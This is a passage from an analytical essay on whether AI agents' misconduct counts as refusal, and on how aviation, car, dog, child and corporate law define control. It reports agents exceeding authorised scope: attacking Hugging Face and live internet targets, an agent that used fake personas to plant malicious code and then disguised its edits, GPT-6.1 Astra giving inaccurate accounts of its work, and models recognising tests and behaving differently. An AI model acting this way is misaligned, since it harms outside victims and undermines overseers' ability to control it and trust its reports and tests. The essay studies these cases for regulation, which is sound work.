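The evidence that the agents had a competing goal is strong, but that goal was not just to get a passing score. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks because the results would help the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this. METR attributes the decision to join the attack to a belief that the group's research would be useful and a general inclination to help "peers". Summerfield and colleagues would be right to distrust the word "peers", because it suggests human feelings,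 and the experiments are better evidence than the word.

If the missing prompt contains a clear order to stay inside the test environment, the attack is a fairly convincing case of refusal. If it contains only a description of the task, the agents broke a limit that OpenAI built into the network but never stated.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

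The 43 runs were not independent, so the nine cannot be treated as a rate of about a fifth. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and used the public messages and accounts it left behind. That agent invented online personas to get malicious code into a real project. When somebody challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without a specific instruction to deceive.

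Whether the agent disobeyed anybody depends on how a court treats implied limits. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, but had not told them what else they could or couldn't do with it. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as people intend, needed such instructions.

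Courts often read unstated limits into a person's authority. A locksmith who agrees to test three doors, for example, doesn't need to be told to leave the neighbours' house alone. It would be reasonable to read similar limits into an AI system's authority. But breaching an implied limit is weaker evidence of refusal than breaching an express one, because the system may not have worked out the limit.

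Faulty set-up explains some of the conduct. AISI reports that in a number of runs a misconfigured prompt made it appear that the agent could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope, although one legal commentary said that nothing in the test environment had malfunctioned. AISI adds that the misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly and still went beyond that scope.

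It is harder to rule out a mistake. AISI describes its evidence as mixed and can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If the agent took the project's maintainer for a character in the exercise, it didn't believe it was deceiving a real person. The edits to its earlier activity don't settle this, since an agent playing an attacker in a simulation would also hide what it had done.

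An incident at Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, was a plain mistake. According to OpenAI, Irregular told the models that they had no internet access and asked them to find hidden information in a simulated environment. A configuration error had connected the environment to the internet, and the target's fictional name happened to match a real domain. A model broke into the real website. It had received a valid instruction and, based on the information it had, was following it. A test for refusal should not cover this case, even though the website's owner has much the same complaint as Hugging Face.

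### GPT-6 Astra and the model that OpenAI shelved

AISI then built a simulation of the summer's incidents and tested GPT-6 Astra in it before OpenAI released the model. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack through open-source software in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which went through a smaller set of tests. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and nothing outside the simulation was at risk.

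This is better evidence of refusal than anything from July, for two reasons. In some tests, AISI had explicitly told Astra that anything not listed as in scope was outside the authorised environment, and Astra attacked unlisted targets anyway. Astra also sometimes identified an action as out of scope in its reasoning, then went ahead on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

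If both things happened in the same run, that run passes all four questions. The limit was valid, the reasoning shows that Astra had received it, Astra could have stopped, and it went on because it was trying to solve the task. It would also be wrong to say that nobody had forbidden the action, since the instruction excluded everything not on the list. A court would want to see the individual transcripts, because 29.2 per cent is a rate of attacks and doesn't show how often Astra broke an explicit limit.

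AISI accepts that Astra's awareness of being in a simulation may have influenced some of its behaviour, but still counts the actions as failures to follow instructions. That seems right for the narrow question of refusal. A pilot in a flight simulator who ignores an order from the control tower has ignored an order, although this doesn't show that he would do the same in the air.

OpenAI, by contrast, says its own tests show that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings may be accurate, since the tests set different tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the July attack, was not reassured by OpenAI's results. He suggested, in comments quoted by the news site Transformer, that OpenAI was "papering over specific problems" and leaving the underlying drives in place. The AISI figures are consistent with his suspicion but don't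 prove it.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests it sometimes carried on with a project without asking the user for permission, or used external tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that a different model escaped during training on 20 September.

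OpenAI has published too little about these tests for anyone to apply the four questions. If a user told the model to check before each step and it didn't, it disobeyed. If the user said nothing about checking, the model exceeded its authority, like an office assistant who buys a more expensive printer than the firm wanted. That may be a serious fault, but it isn't a refusal. Likewise, the inaccurate accounts could be either deception or error.

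The likely cause doesn't suggest defiance either. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An agent trained to push through obstacles may treat a limit as one more obstacle. OpenAI still plans to investigate the cause.

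OpenAI compared the model's general tendency with a standard, decided that it fell short, and shelved the model, much as a car maker might hold back a car whose brakes were worse than last year's. OpenAI could make that decision without finding that the model had refused to do anything.

### Where the evidence runs out

The table gives the most likely answer to each question.

| Case | Valid instruction? | Received? | Could follow it? | Acted against it for a competing goal? | Other explanation |
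|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown test without a warning | No, only a notice | Not applicable | Not applicable | No instruction to act against | Ambiguity |
| Shutdown test with a warning | Yes, but in tension with the task | Yes, but often doubted | Yes | Yes, in some runs | Ambiguity |
| Hugging Face attack | Unknown | Probably, in some form | Yes | Yes, if there was one | Impossible tasks |
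| AISI's live runs | Implied | Uncertain | Yes | Probably | Faulty prompts, mistake |
| Irregular's test | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the model understood it | No | Mistake, faulty set-up |
| AISI's simulation, explicit limit | Yes | Yes, in some runs | Yes | Probably | Awareness of the simulation |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Too much persistence |

Competing goals are fairly easy to find, which is a problem for the view that only people can refuse. Instructions are harder to establish, because the people in charge either never gave a clear one or haven't published it. A law that applies only when a system refuses would therefore give developers a reason not to write clear instructions. A developer that writes nothing can say that its model had no instruction to disobey, whereas a written instruction such as "do not contact any outside system" would be evidence of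 disobedience if the model contacted one.

Independent investigators could remove some of the doubt. The Decoder reports that METR wants inquiries into agents' misbehaviour to establish the conditions of the incident, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it took active steps to deceive people, and what training may have reinforced the behaviour. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, but publishing the prompt used in the Hugging Face attack would show within hours whether there was a valid instruction.

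## How law already defines control over aircraft, cars, animals, children and companies

Engineers and sceptics disagree about whether anyone can define control precisely enough for a statute. Legislatures and courts have long tried to define it for aeroplanes, dogs, teenagers, companies and armies. Some of their definitions work well, such as the American airliner rule that limits, in pounds, the force a pilot may have to use on the controls. Others have failed, such as the New York law that let judges lock up disobedient teenagers for being "morally depraved". A federal court struck it down in 1971 because the phrase was too vague.

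This record mostly supports the engineers' view. But the definitions that work best assume that the controller and the thing controlled stay much the same between inspections, and AI systems often don't.

### How hard a pilot may have to pull

Before an airliner can carry passengers in the United States, its maker must show the Federal Aviation Administration that pilots can control it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.143 General* (2014) requires a large aeroplane to be "safely controllable and maneuverable" during takeoff, climb, level flight, descent and landing. A pilot must be able to move smoothly from one flight condition to another without exceptional skill, alertness or strength, and without risking overloading the airframe, even if the most critical engine suddenly fails. For ordinary wheel-type controls, the rule also limits how many pounds of force a pilot may have to apply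 during the tests.

| How the pilot applies the force | Nose up or down | Rolling the wings | Nose left or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefly, with two hands | 75 | 50 | – |
| Briefly, with one hand | 50 | 25 | – |
| Briefly, with the feet | – | – | 150 |
| For a long time | 10 | 5 | 20 |

The force limits for aircraft controls describe a relation between the pilot and the machine. A pilot can pull with 75 pounds for a few seconds in an emergency but not for hours, so the long-term limit is much lower. An inspector can check both limits with a force gauge.

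The rule also guards against controls so light that a pilot could overstress the aeroplane by accident. An AI agent that deleted a customer's entire mailbox because of one carelessly worded sentence would fail a comparable test, even though it obeyed immediately.

The list of stated conditions has grown, sometimes after accidents. The 2014 edition required aircraft makers to allow for one set of icing conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) adds a second set, for freezing drizzle and rain. Regulators adopted it in November 2014, twenty years after an airliner crashed in such weather in Indiana, killing 68 people. The list in an AI statute would probably grow the same way, since few people would have thought to include agents with a message board before seeing an example.

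The controllability rule did not prevent two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft from crashing within two years after the FAA approved the model in 2017, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Investigators found that Boeing had expected pilots to recognise and correct the fault faster than the crews did. Boeing's mistake was about pilots' alertness. The rule sets figures for strength but none for alertness, requiring only that flying the aircraft not demand an "exceptional" amount of it.

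That is also the harder problem with AI agents, where the overseer needs attention rather than physical strength. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Checking one every ten seconds without sleeping would have taken a person about 194 hours, but the agents produced them in at most 144. A regulator could limit how much an overseer has to read in an hour, as the FAA limits how hard a pilot has to pull on the controls.

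The FAA takes a looser approach to small aeroplanes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) required quantitative tests of the control forces if there was doubt about whether a pilot would be strong enough. The FAA has since rewritten that part of the code, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Standards* (2020) lists a section on controllability and another on "accepted means of compliance". The new rules describe the result the maker must achieve, and the maker can show that it has done so by following an industry standard that the FAA has accepted. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but it moves the numbers out of the law and into documents the industry helps to write.

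### The share of drivers who could avoid a crash

ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, defines controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm "through the timely reactions of the driver", as quoted in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026). The standard is not a law, and carmakers apply it themselves.

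ISO 26262 sorts faults into four classes by how controllable they are. C0 means controllable in general. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists the other three as simply controllable (C1), normally controllable (C2) and difficult to control or uncontrollable (C3). According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, a fault belongs in C2 if at least 90 per cent of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm, and in C3 if fewer can.

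If a fault could make a car's steering pull to the left at motorway speed, engineers estimate how often cars are in that situation (exposure, up to E4), how bad the injuries would be (severity, up to S3) and how many drivers could hold the lane (controllability, up to C3 when the fewest could). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the highest total, 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, brings the strictest safety requirements. If 95 per cent of drivers could hold the lane, the controllability rating would drop to C2 and the total to 9, and the requirements would be one level less strict.

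Calling a fault "uncontrollable" therefore determines how much work the carmaker must do to make it unlikely, but is not a ban. Legislators who worry that control comes in degrees could likewise impose heavier duties where control is weaker, instead of looking for the point at which control disappears.

The percentage is less exact than it looks. Electronic Design points out that engineers have to make many assumptions even with the standard's own examples. Nobody can expose thousands of ordinary drivers to a dangerous fault to count how many crash. The assumptions can still matter in court. In 2018, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* reported that Germany and some other countries excused a manufacturer that could prove the state of technology had not allowed it to find or avoid a defect. The paper also reported that ISO 26262 was taken as a more or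 less complete account of that technology for functional safety.

The controllability rating stops working when nobody is driving, because it can't distinguish good designs from bad ones if every driverless car gets the worst class. At automation level 3 and above, where the car drives itself at least some of the time, the rating generally rises to C3, the worst class, because the person inside may be unable to take over. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls controllability "potentially problematic" for vehicles without a crew.

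Shinde and colleagues would replace the driver's reaction with the car's own ability to fall back to a safe state, and add a measure of how well people outside the car can predict what it will do. The fallback may well make cars safer, but it makes the system its own controller, which is not what legislators mean by human control of AI. The measure of predictability is more useful, because a pedestrian who can see that a car is about to turn can step back, whereas Hugging Face had no such warning.

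### Dogs that are dangerously out of control

A dog, unlike an airliner, acts on its own, and the law holds people responsible for it without treating it as a wrongdoer. The *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* defines a dog as "dangerously out of control" whenever somebody has good reason to fear that it will "injure any person", even if no injury follows. The definition excludes dogs that the police are using lawfully, and Parliament has since extended it to cover fear of injury to assistance dogs.

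Section 3 of the Act, *Keeping dogs under proper control*, makes both the owner and whoever was in charge of the dog at the time guilty of an offence. An owner who had left the dog with somebody else has a defence if he reasonably believed that person was fit to look after it. In England and Wales the maximum sentence is six months in prison if the dog hurts nobody, five years if it injures a person and 14 years if that person dies.

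In dog law, a near miss is already an offence, and an injury only raises the penalty. Under SB 53, a loss of control does not count as an incident until somebody is injured or killed. Dog law seems a much better model for reporting AI incidents.

A dog can be out of control in law even when it is on a lead. In the Court of Appeal's *Gedminintaite, R. v* (2008), a Rottweiler called Rocky was being walked on a lead when he turned and bit a passing boy. Rocky had never shown any tendency to attack, but the judges thought he had obviously not been under control. A lead, like an off switch, is only a means of control, and Rocky's handler had not used hers in time to prevent the bite.

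The judges relied mostly on the fact that Rocky had bitten someone as evidence that he was out of control. If every bite proved a loss of control, control would not be a separate test. *Dangerous Dog Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, avoids this by stating that an injury doesn't settle the question, and that a provoked dog may differ from one that attacked for no apparent reason. But the guidance also accepts that a dog can be dangerously out of control even without grounds to fear an injury, because the Court of Appeal held that the statutory definition isn't the only one. The limits of the offence are therefore rather unclear, but it still works in practice because most cases involve a dog that has plainly frightened or hurt somebody.

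Prosecutors must prove that something the owner did or failed to do contributed to the dog getting out of control, but not that the owner was reckless or had any reason to expect trouble. *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025) explains that a 2014 judgment confirmed that owners are not liable if another person alone caused the dog to get out of control. In that case, the police had broken down the owner's front door. An AI statute could use the same limit to excuse a developer whose agents escaped only because an outsider sabotaged its network.

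If a legislature replaced "dog" with "AI agent" and "injure any person" with "enter another person's computer without permission", there would have been grounds to fear that the agents would do this by 11 July at the latest, when the attack on Hugging Face began, and arguably from 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet without authorisation. An official would need the logs to decide whether such grounds existed, but would not need a theory of what the agents wanted.

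Dog law is also a useful guide to orders to stop, which depend on future danger. *Reasonable grounds* (Bezant-Gahan, 2022) describes a ruling that the police could seize a dog because of its conduct on an earlier occasion, even if it was behaving well when they took it. Magistrates can also impose what are effectively operating conditions under an older statute of 1871, by ordering the owner of a dangerous dog to muzzle it, keep it on a lead or keep it out of certain places, whether or not it has injured anyone.

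The Act's other main approach is to ban types of dog, such as the pit bull terrier and, since February 2024, the XL Bully, unless the owner has a certificate of exemption. This is regulation by status, like a limit on the computing power used to train a model. The ban isn't easy to apply. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, a dog belongs to a banned type if it has a substantial number of that type's physical characteristics, so prosecutors nearly always need an expert to examine it. The court then presumes that the dog is of the banned type unless the owner shows otherwise. *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2021), an article in the UK Journal of Animal Law, records complaints that the Act is ineffectual and demonises breeds whether or not the dog has been aggressive. A status rule is worth having only if the status is easier to check than the danger and a good guide to it, and critics say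 a dog's shape is a poor guide.

### Wolves, and sorting AI agents like dogs

The common law is stricter about wild animals. As the Future of Life Institute explains, a farmer who keeps a wolf as a pet is strictly liable for any harm it causes if it escapes. The individual wolf's character doesn't matter. In 1957 an English judge held a circus liable after one of its elephants, frightened by a dog, knocked over a booth and injured the people inside. He accepted that this elephant was as tame as a cow, but the law treated all elephants as dangerous.

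At Harvard, the law lecturer Jordi Weinstock, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the scientist Joshua Joseph want to apply the same tradition to AI. Weinstock describes their Canine Agentic Framework in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). It sorts AI agents by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are. An agent's domestication depends mainly on whether somebody will answer for it.

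| | Accountable owner | No accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock adds strays, agents that somebody set running and forgot. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* reports that, to deal with ownerless agents, the three would have agents carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owner and permissions. A bank, for example, could then block any agent without a tag from its website. For agents that nobody can trace to a person, Weinstock suggests liability like a company's, backed by insurance pools or a compensation fund.

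The framework is useful for thinking about who pays, but less useful as a definition of control, because domesticity combines two different things. Weinstock describes it to the Harvard Gazette as an agent's relationship to a responsible party "or how much you can control the AI system". The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had a responsible party but were out of its control. Harvard Magazine presents the attack as a version of the wolf scenario, but the agents' owner is now known, and California has sued it. They were more like escaped pit bulls. A regulator who classed them as wolves would look for ways to cope without an owner, even though they had one.

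The word "wolf" could also mislead a drafter. The traditional rule makes the keeper of a wild animal strictly liable, but the framework's wolf has no keeper, so a court cannot use that rule to decide whom a victim can sue.

A dog also stays in its class, but an AI agent may not. Weinstock says that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, and a user can give it a bank card in a minute. The law would therefore have to classify the agent with its tools and permissions, rather than the model. A commentary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects to comparisons between dogs and robots because dogs have traits that exist before any human intervention. If that is right, the law has reason to be harder on AI developers than on dog owners, since a developer shapes far more of what its system does.

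### Children beyond their parents' control

Many American states have had laws about "ungovernable" or "wayward" minors. A child can understand an order and refuse it, so these laws are the closest precedent for calling something uncooperative. Several children challenged the laws in court, arguing that they were too vague to be valid.

That rule comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. Its main purposes are to give people fair notice of what the law forbids and to give the police and courts guidance so that they don't enforce it arbitrarily. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on both purposes in 1972 when it struck down a vagrancy ordinance in Jacksonville, Florida, that gave the police almost unlimited discretion.

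New York's wayward minor law dated from 1923. According to Time, it had allowed the state to imprison thousands of young people who had never committed a crime. In *Gesicki v. Oswald* (1971), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York considered the part of the law that applied to people aged 16 to 21 who wilfully disobeyed a parent's lawful commands or ran away from home, and who were also "morally depraved" or in danger of becoming so. They could spend up to three years in an adult prison. One of the three plaintiffs, Marion Johnson, had refused to give up her baby for adoption. She said her social worker told her that if she had signed the papers, she wouldn't be going to prison.

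The court held that "morally depraved" was far too vague for a penal law. It reasoned that a teenager could hardly know what morality required when philosophers and theologians had argued about it for centuries without agreeing. The court also objected that the phrase describes a condition rather than conduct, and a state may not punish someone for a condition. It expressed no view on whether "wilfully disobedient" was too vague. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1972 without an opinion.

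Challenges to similar laws failed when the wording concerned disobedience and control:

- In District of Columbia Court of Appeals' *District of Columbia v. BJR* (1975), the words were "habitually disobedient" and "ungovernable". The girl had run away five times in four years.
- In New York Court of Appeals' *In re Patricia A* (1972), they included "incorrigible, ungovernable or habitually disobedient and beyond the lawful control" of a parent.
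- In Washington Court of Appeals' *In Re the Welfare of Jackson* (1972), they were "beyond the control and power of his parents". A girl called Jennifer Moore had skipped school, taken dangerous drugs and stayed out at night without telling her foster parents where she was.

These phrases did better than "morally depraved" partly because they involve a particular controller (a parent or guardian) and, in two of the laws, a pattern of disobedience. But the comparison is imperfect because New York could send wayward minors to adult prisons, and judges are stricter about vagueness when the punishment is severe. The New York Court of Appeals had also upheld "morally depraved" in 1966, so two courts disagreed about whether the phrase was clear enough.

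The judges in the District of Columbia also refused to consider hypothetical children. Someone whose conduct clearly fits a law generally can't have it struck down because it might be unclear for somebody else. A developer whose agents had killed a person would face the same obstacle if it challenged the phrase "loss of control" in SB 53. Courts are also more lenient towards business regulation with civil penalties, so SB 53 would probably survive. Its wording may still be poor, because the constitutional test is mostly about whether a law gives fair warning in clear cases, and a company deciding whether to file a report needs an answer in doubtful ones.

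Washington's statute contains a distinction that AI bills lack. One clause covered a child whose parents were unwilling or unable to exercise proper control, and another covered a child who was beyond their control because of the child's "conduct or nature". The court explained that the first clause required proof of the parents' failings and the second required proof of the child's conduct. Only a child under the second clause could be sent to an institution. An AI statute could similarly separate cases where a developer failed to watch its agents from cases where agents resisted a developer that was watching. Most of what went wrong in July belongs in the first category, though the false log entries belong in the second.

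These laws could be unfair even when they survived a vagueness challenge. The New York statute covered girls until 18 but boys only until 16, and the court in Patricia A. struck down that difference. How ungovernable a child is also depends on how much the parent forbids, and the same is true of a chatbot and its operator. In 1974 Congress began to withhold some federal money from states that locked children up for conduct that would be legal for an adult.

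### Power over a company and control over an army

The law of organisations covers who controls a group whose members make their own decisions. Under American securities law, a person who controls a wrongdoer is also liable, unless the controller acted in good faith and did not induce the wrong. Congress left "control" undefined in 1934 because a House committee thought it would be nearly impossible to list all the ways of exercising it. The Securities and Exchange Commission later defined control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or some other means, so a person can have control without using it.

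Under another statute, the Investment Company Act of 1940, anyone who owns more than 25 per cent of a company's voting shares is presumed to control it, and anyone who owns less is presumed not to. Evidence can overturn either presumption. It is usually clear who controls a company, but courts still disagree about borderline cases and about whether a plaintiff must show that the controller took part in the wrongdoing.

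A general test with a numerical presumption would suit AI well. A statute could define control as the power to direct, correct or stop a system, and presume that a developer has lost control if its agent is still running an hour after entering an outside computer. This would give an inspector a number to start from, and the developer could try to prove otherwise, so the number wouldn't force an absurd result in an unusual case.

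When drafters don't settle what somebody must control, courts can adopt different tests, as they have in international law. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for the crimes of the contras, rebels in Nicaragua, just because it had financed, trained and armed them. To be responsible, it would have needed "effective control" of the particular operations in which the rebels committed those crimes. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups. A state can meet this test by paying for a group and helping to plan its military activity.

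The two tests later led to different results for the same army. The tribunal had found that Belgrade had overall control of the Bosnian Serb forces in 1992. In 2007 the International Court of Justice kept its own test and held that Serbia was not responsible for committing the genocide at Srebrenica in 1995, although Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent it. The difference is partly justified because the tribunal was deciding whether the war was international, while the Court was deciding whether a state was responsible for a massacre.

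Whether OpenAI had control in July also depends on whether the test is overall or effective control. It launched the agents, gave them their tools and could have ended their runs, which looks like overall control. But nobody at OpenAI directed the attack, so it had no effective control of that operation. If developers were liable only for operations they effectively controlled, they would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what their agents were doing. The duty to prevent genocide avoids this problem because a state can breach it without directing anyone. A developer could likewise breach a duty to keep control without directing its agents.

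### What the workable definitions share

| Definition | Who must have control | Stated conditions | What officials look at | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on airliners | A pilot without exceptional skill or strength | Phases of flight, engine failure, ice | Handling and force in pounds | Still in force, with conditions added |
| ISO 26262 | An average driver | A particular fault in a particular situation | Share of drivers who avoid harm | Breaks down without a driver |
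| Dangerous Dogs Act, section 3 | The owner or person in charge | Any occasion | The dog's behaviour | In regular use, with blurred edges |
| "Ungovernable" minors | A parent or guardian | Lawful commands | Repeated disobedience | Survived several challenges |
| "Morally depraved" minors | Nobody | None | Nothing definite | Void |
| US securities law | Whoever has the power to direct | None fixed | Votes, contracts and influence | In use, with disputes at the edges |
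| "Effective control" | A state | A particular operation | Orders and direction | Courts disagree about the test |

The definitions that work identify a controller and depend on things an official can observe. The best also state the conditions. The definition suggested by the engineers' view requires these details, among others, so it is less new than it looks.

Hardly any of these legal definitions of control depends on what the controlled thing wants. This is nearly true even for children. In a District of Columbia case, the judges counted the times a girl had run away and didn't inquire into her motives.

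Numerical thresholds are less useful for defining control than they may seem. Courts constantly apply dog law, which has none, and engineers can only estimate the percentage in ISO 26262. But a definition without numbers needs a long line of decided cases to settle its meaning, and AI law doesn't have those cases yet.

### Where AI differs

A dog is in one place and usually has one owner, but an AI model can run as thousands of copies, and anyone who gets hold of the weights can start more. The FAA handles part of this problem for aircraft by approving a design and then checking that each aircraft matches it. But airline passengers can't copy an aircraft, and aircraft don't leave messages for one another, as copies of a model can. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no single company controls every copy, so a statute would have to treat whoever runs a copy as its controller.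 Copying does make inspection easier, because inspectors can give the same command to a thousand identical copies and count the failures. They couldn't run a similar test to find out how often Rocky would bite a passing boy.

AI systems also change more often than aeroplanes. A manufacturer needs the FAA's approval for a major change to a certified design, and such changes are slow and expensive. An AI developer can alter a model's weights, instructions or tools many times a year, and agents can change their own situation in the middle of a task, as they did when they built a message board. A certificate of controllability would hardly ever be valid if it lapsed with every change, and would soon be out of date if it never lapsed. Dog law avoids this problem by judging each occasion separately. That approach suits a duty to report events, but it can't establish whether a system is safe to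 switch on.

The most serious difference is that an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas an aeroplane's controls work the same way whether or not an inspector is on board. Some cars have also behaved better under inspection. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only while it lasted. Engineers had installed that software deliberately, and regulators could catch it by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model may recognise a test without anyone having designed it to, and it can be hard to build a test that the model can't tell from real work. If it does behave differently, a perfect score for obeying the stop command may show only how it behaves during tests.

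## Whether a system's controllability can be proved

If an AI model behaved the same way in tests as it does at work, a developer could prove how reliably it obeys a stop command by giving the command repeatedly and counting the failures. Showing that the model obeys at least 99 per cent of the time would take 299 trials without a failure, which is not many for a company that launches tens of thousands of agents on one test.

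Models often recognise tests, and a stop command only helps once somebody notices that an agent needs stopping. A developer can therefore prove quite a lot about its off switch but much less about its monitoring, which failed in July. When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on which party has to prove what.

### Counting the trials

Let p be the probability that a system obeys a single stop command. If the trials don't affect each other, the probability that it obeys n commands in a row is pⁿ. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.99 needs enough trials that a system below that standard would get through all of them no more than 5 per cent of the time:

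0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.07, so the tester needs 299 trials. For 99.9 per cent reliability, the same calculation gives ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, so she needs 2,995.

As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed to rule out a failure rate is three divided by that rate. This number rises quickly for groups of agents. To stop 1,200 agents reliably, a developer would need a failure rate of one in 120,000, and testing for that rate would take about 360,000 trials.

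"95 per cent confidence" means that an unreliable system would pass such a test at most one time in twenty, not that the system has a 95 per cent chance of being reliable. A developer could exploit this by repeating the test until the system passed. If a system obeys only 99 per cent of the time, a developer that runs the 299 trials 14 times has a better than even chance of at least one perfect result to show an inspector. The inspector therefore has to see every trial, including those from abandoned tests.

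The test can also reject good systems. A system that obeys 999 times in 1,000 has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. A regulator could instead run 473 trials and accept one failure, which would support the same claim if the regulator set that rule before testing began.

### What the trials have to be like

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't make another more or less likely. Giving the same command to the same model in the same situation 299 times mostly tests that situation. If the trials come in batches of ten that always succeed or fail together, the tester has only about 30 independent results. Thirty successes with no failures support a claim of about 90 per cent reliability instead of 99.

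The trials also have to represent the conditions in which people will rely on the command. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one problem for a long time. When staff used it internally, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI sensibly paused access and built new tests from those failures, but the new tests cover only failures that somebody had already seen.

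A developer can fix much of this with more work, by varying the tasks, tools and number of agents and by sampling situations from real use. A test is much harder to fix if the model detects that it is being tested.

### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that can tell when it is being tested may obey the stop command in all 299 trials but ignore it after it is deployed.

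Researchers can measure whether a model can tell tests from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked up to five yes-or-no questions about each record, such as whether the conversation seemed to arise naturally. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real work. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors.

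A model that can recognise a test when asked might never do so unprompted. Evidence about what models do unprompted comes from their chains of thought. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that written signs of awareness rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. They also cite a 2026 study of OpenAI's o3, in which "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, emerged from training meant only to make the model more capable. In the DeepMind shutdown experiments, Gemini's chains of thought often included the suggestion that the shutdown notice might be part of a puzzle.

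These written signs probably undercount how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise one without writing that it has. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI acknowledged in December that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

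Recognising a test sometimes changes how a model behaves. Li and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on safety tests by altering the part of its internal activity associated with test awareness. A model may behave better when it detects signs that somebody is watching, or worse when it detects signs that it is in a simulation where nothing has consequences. A bad result may therefore be misleading too, and developers will dispute bad results on that ground.

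Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of its trials as tests and always obeys in those. Only about 60 of the 299 trials then show what it does when it believes the situation is real, and 60 trials without a failure support a claim that it obeys only about 95 per cent of the time. A tester who knew the 80 per cent figure could make up the loss by running 1,495 trials. But if the model recognised every trial as a test, no number of trials would be enough.

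It would help to make tests more realistic and to give the stop command at random to agents doing ordinary paid work, much as regulators caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road. But customers would tolerate only a limited number of interruptions, and most ordinary work gives an agent no reason to break into anything. Nobody can responsibly put an agent in a position to attack a real hospital to see whether it stops.

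### The switch and the person who uses it

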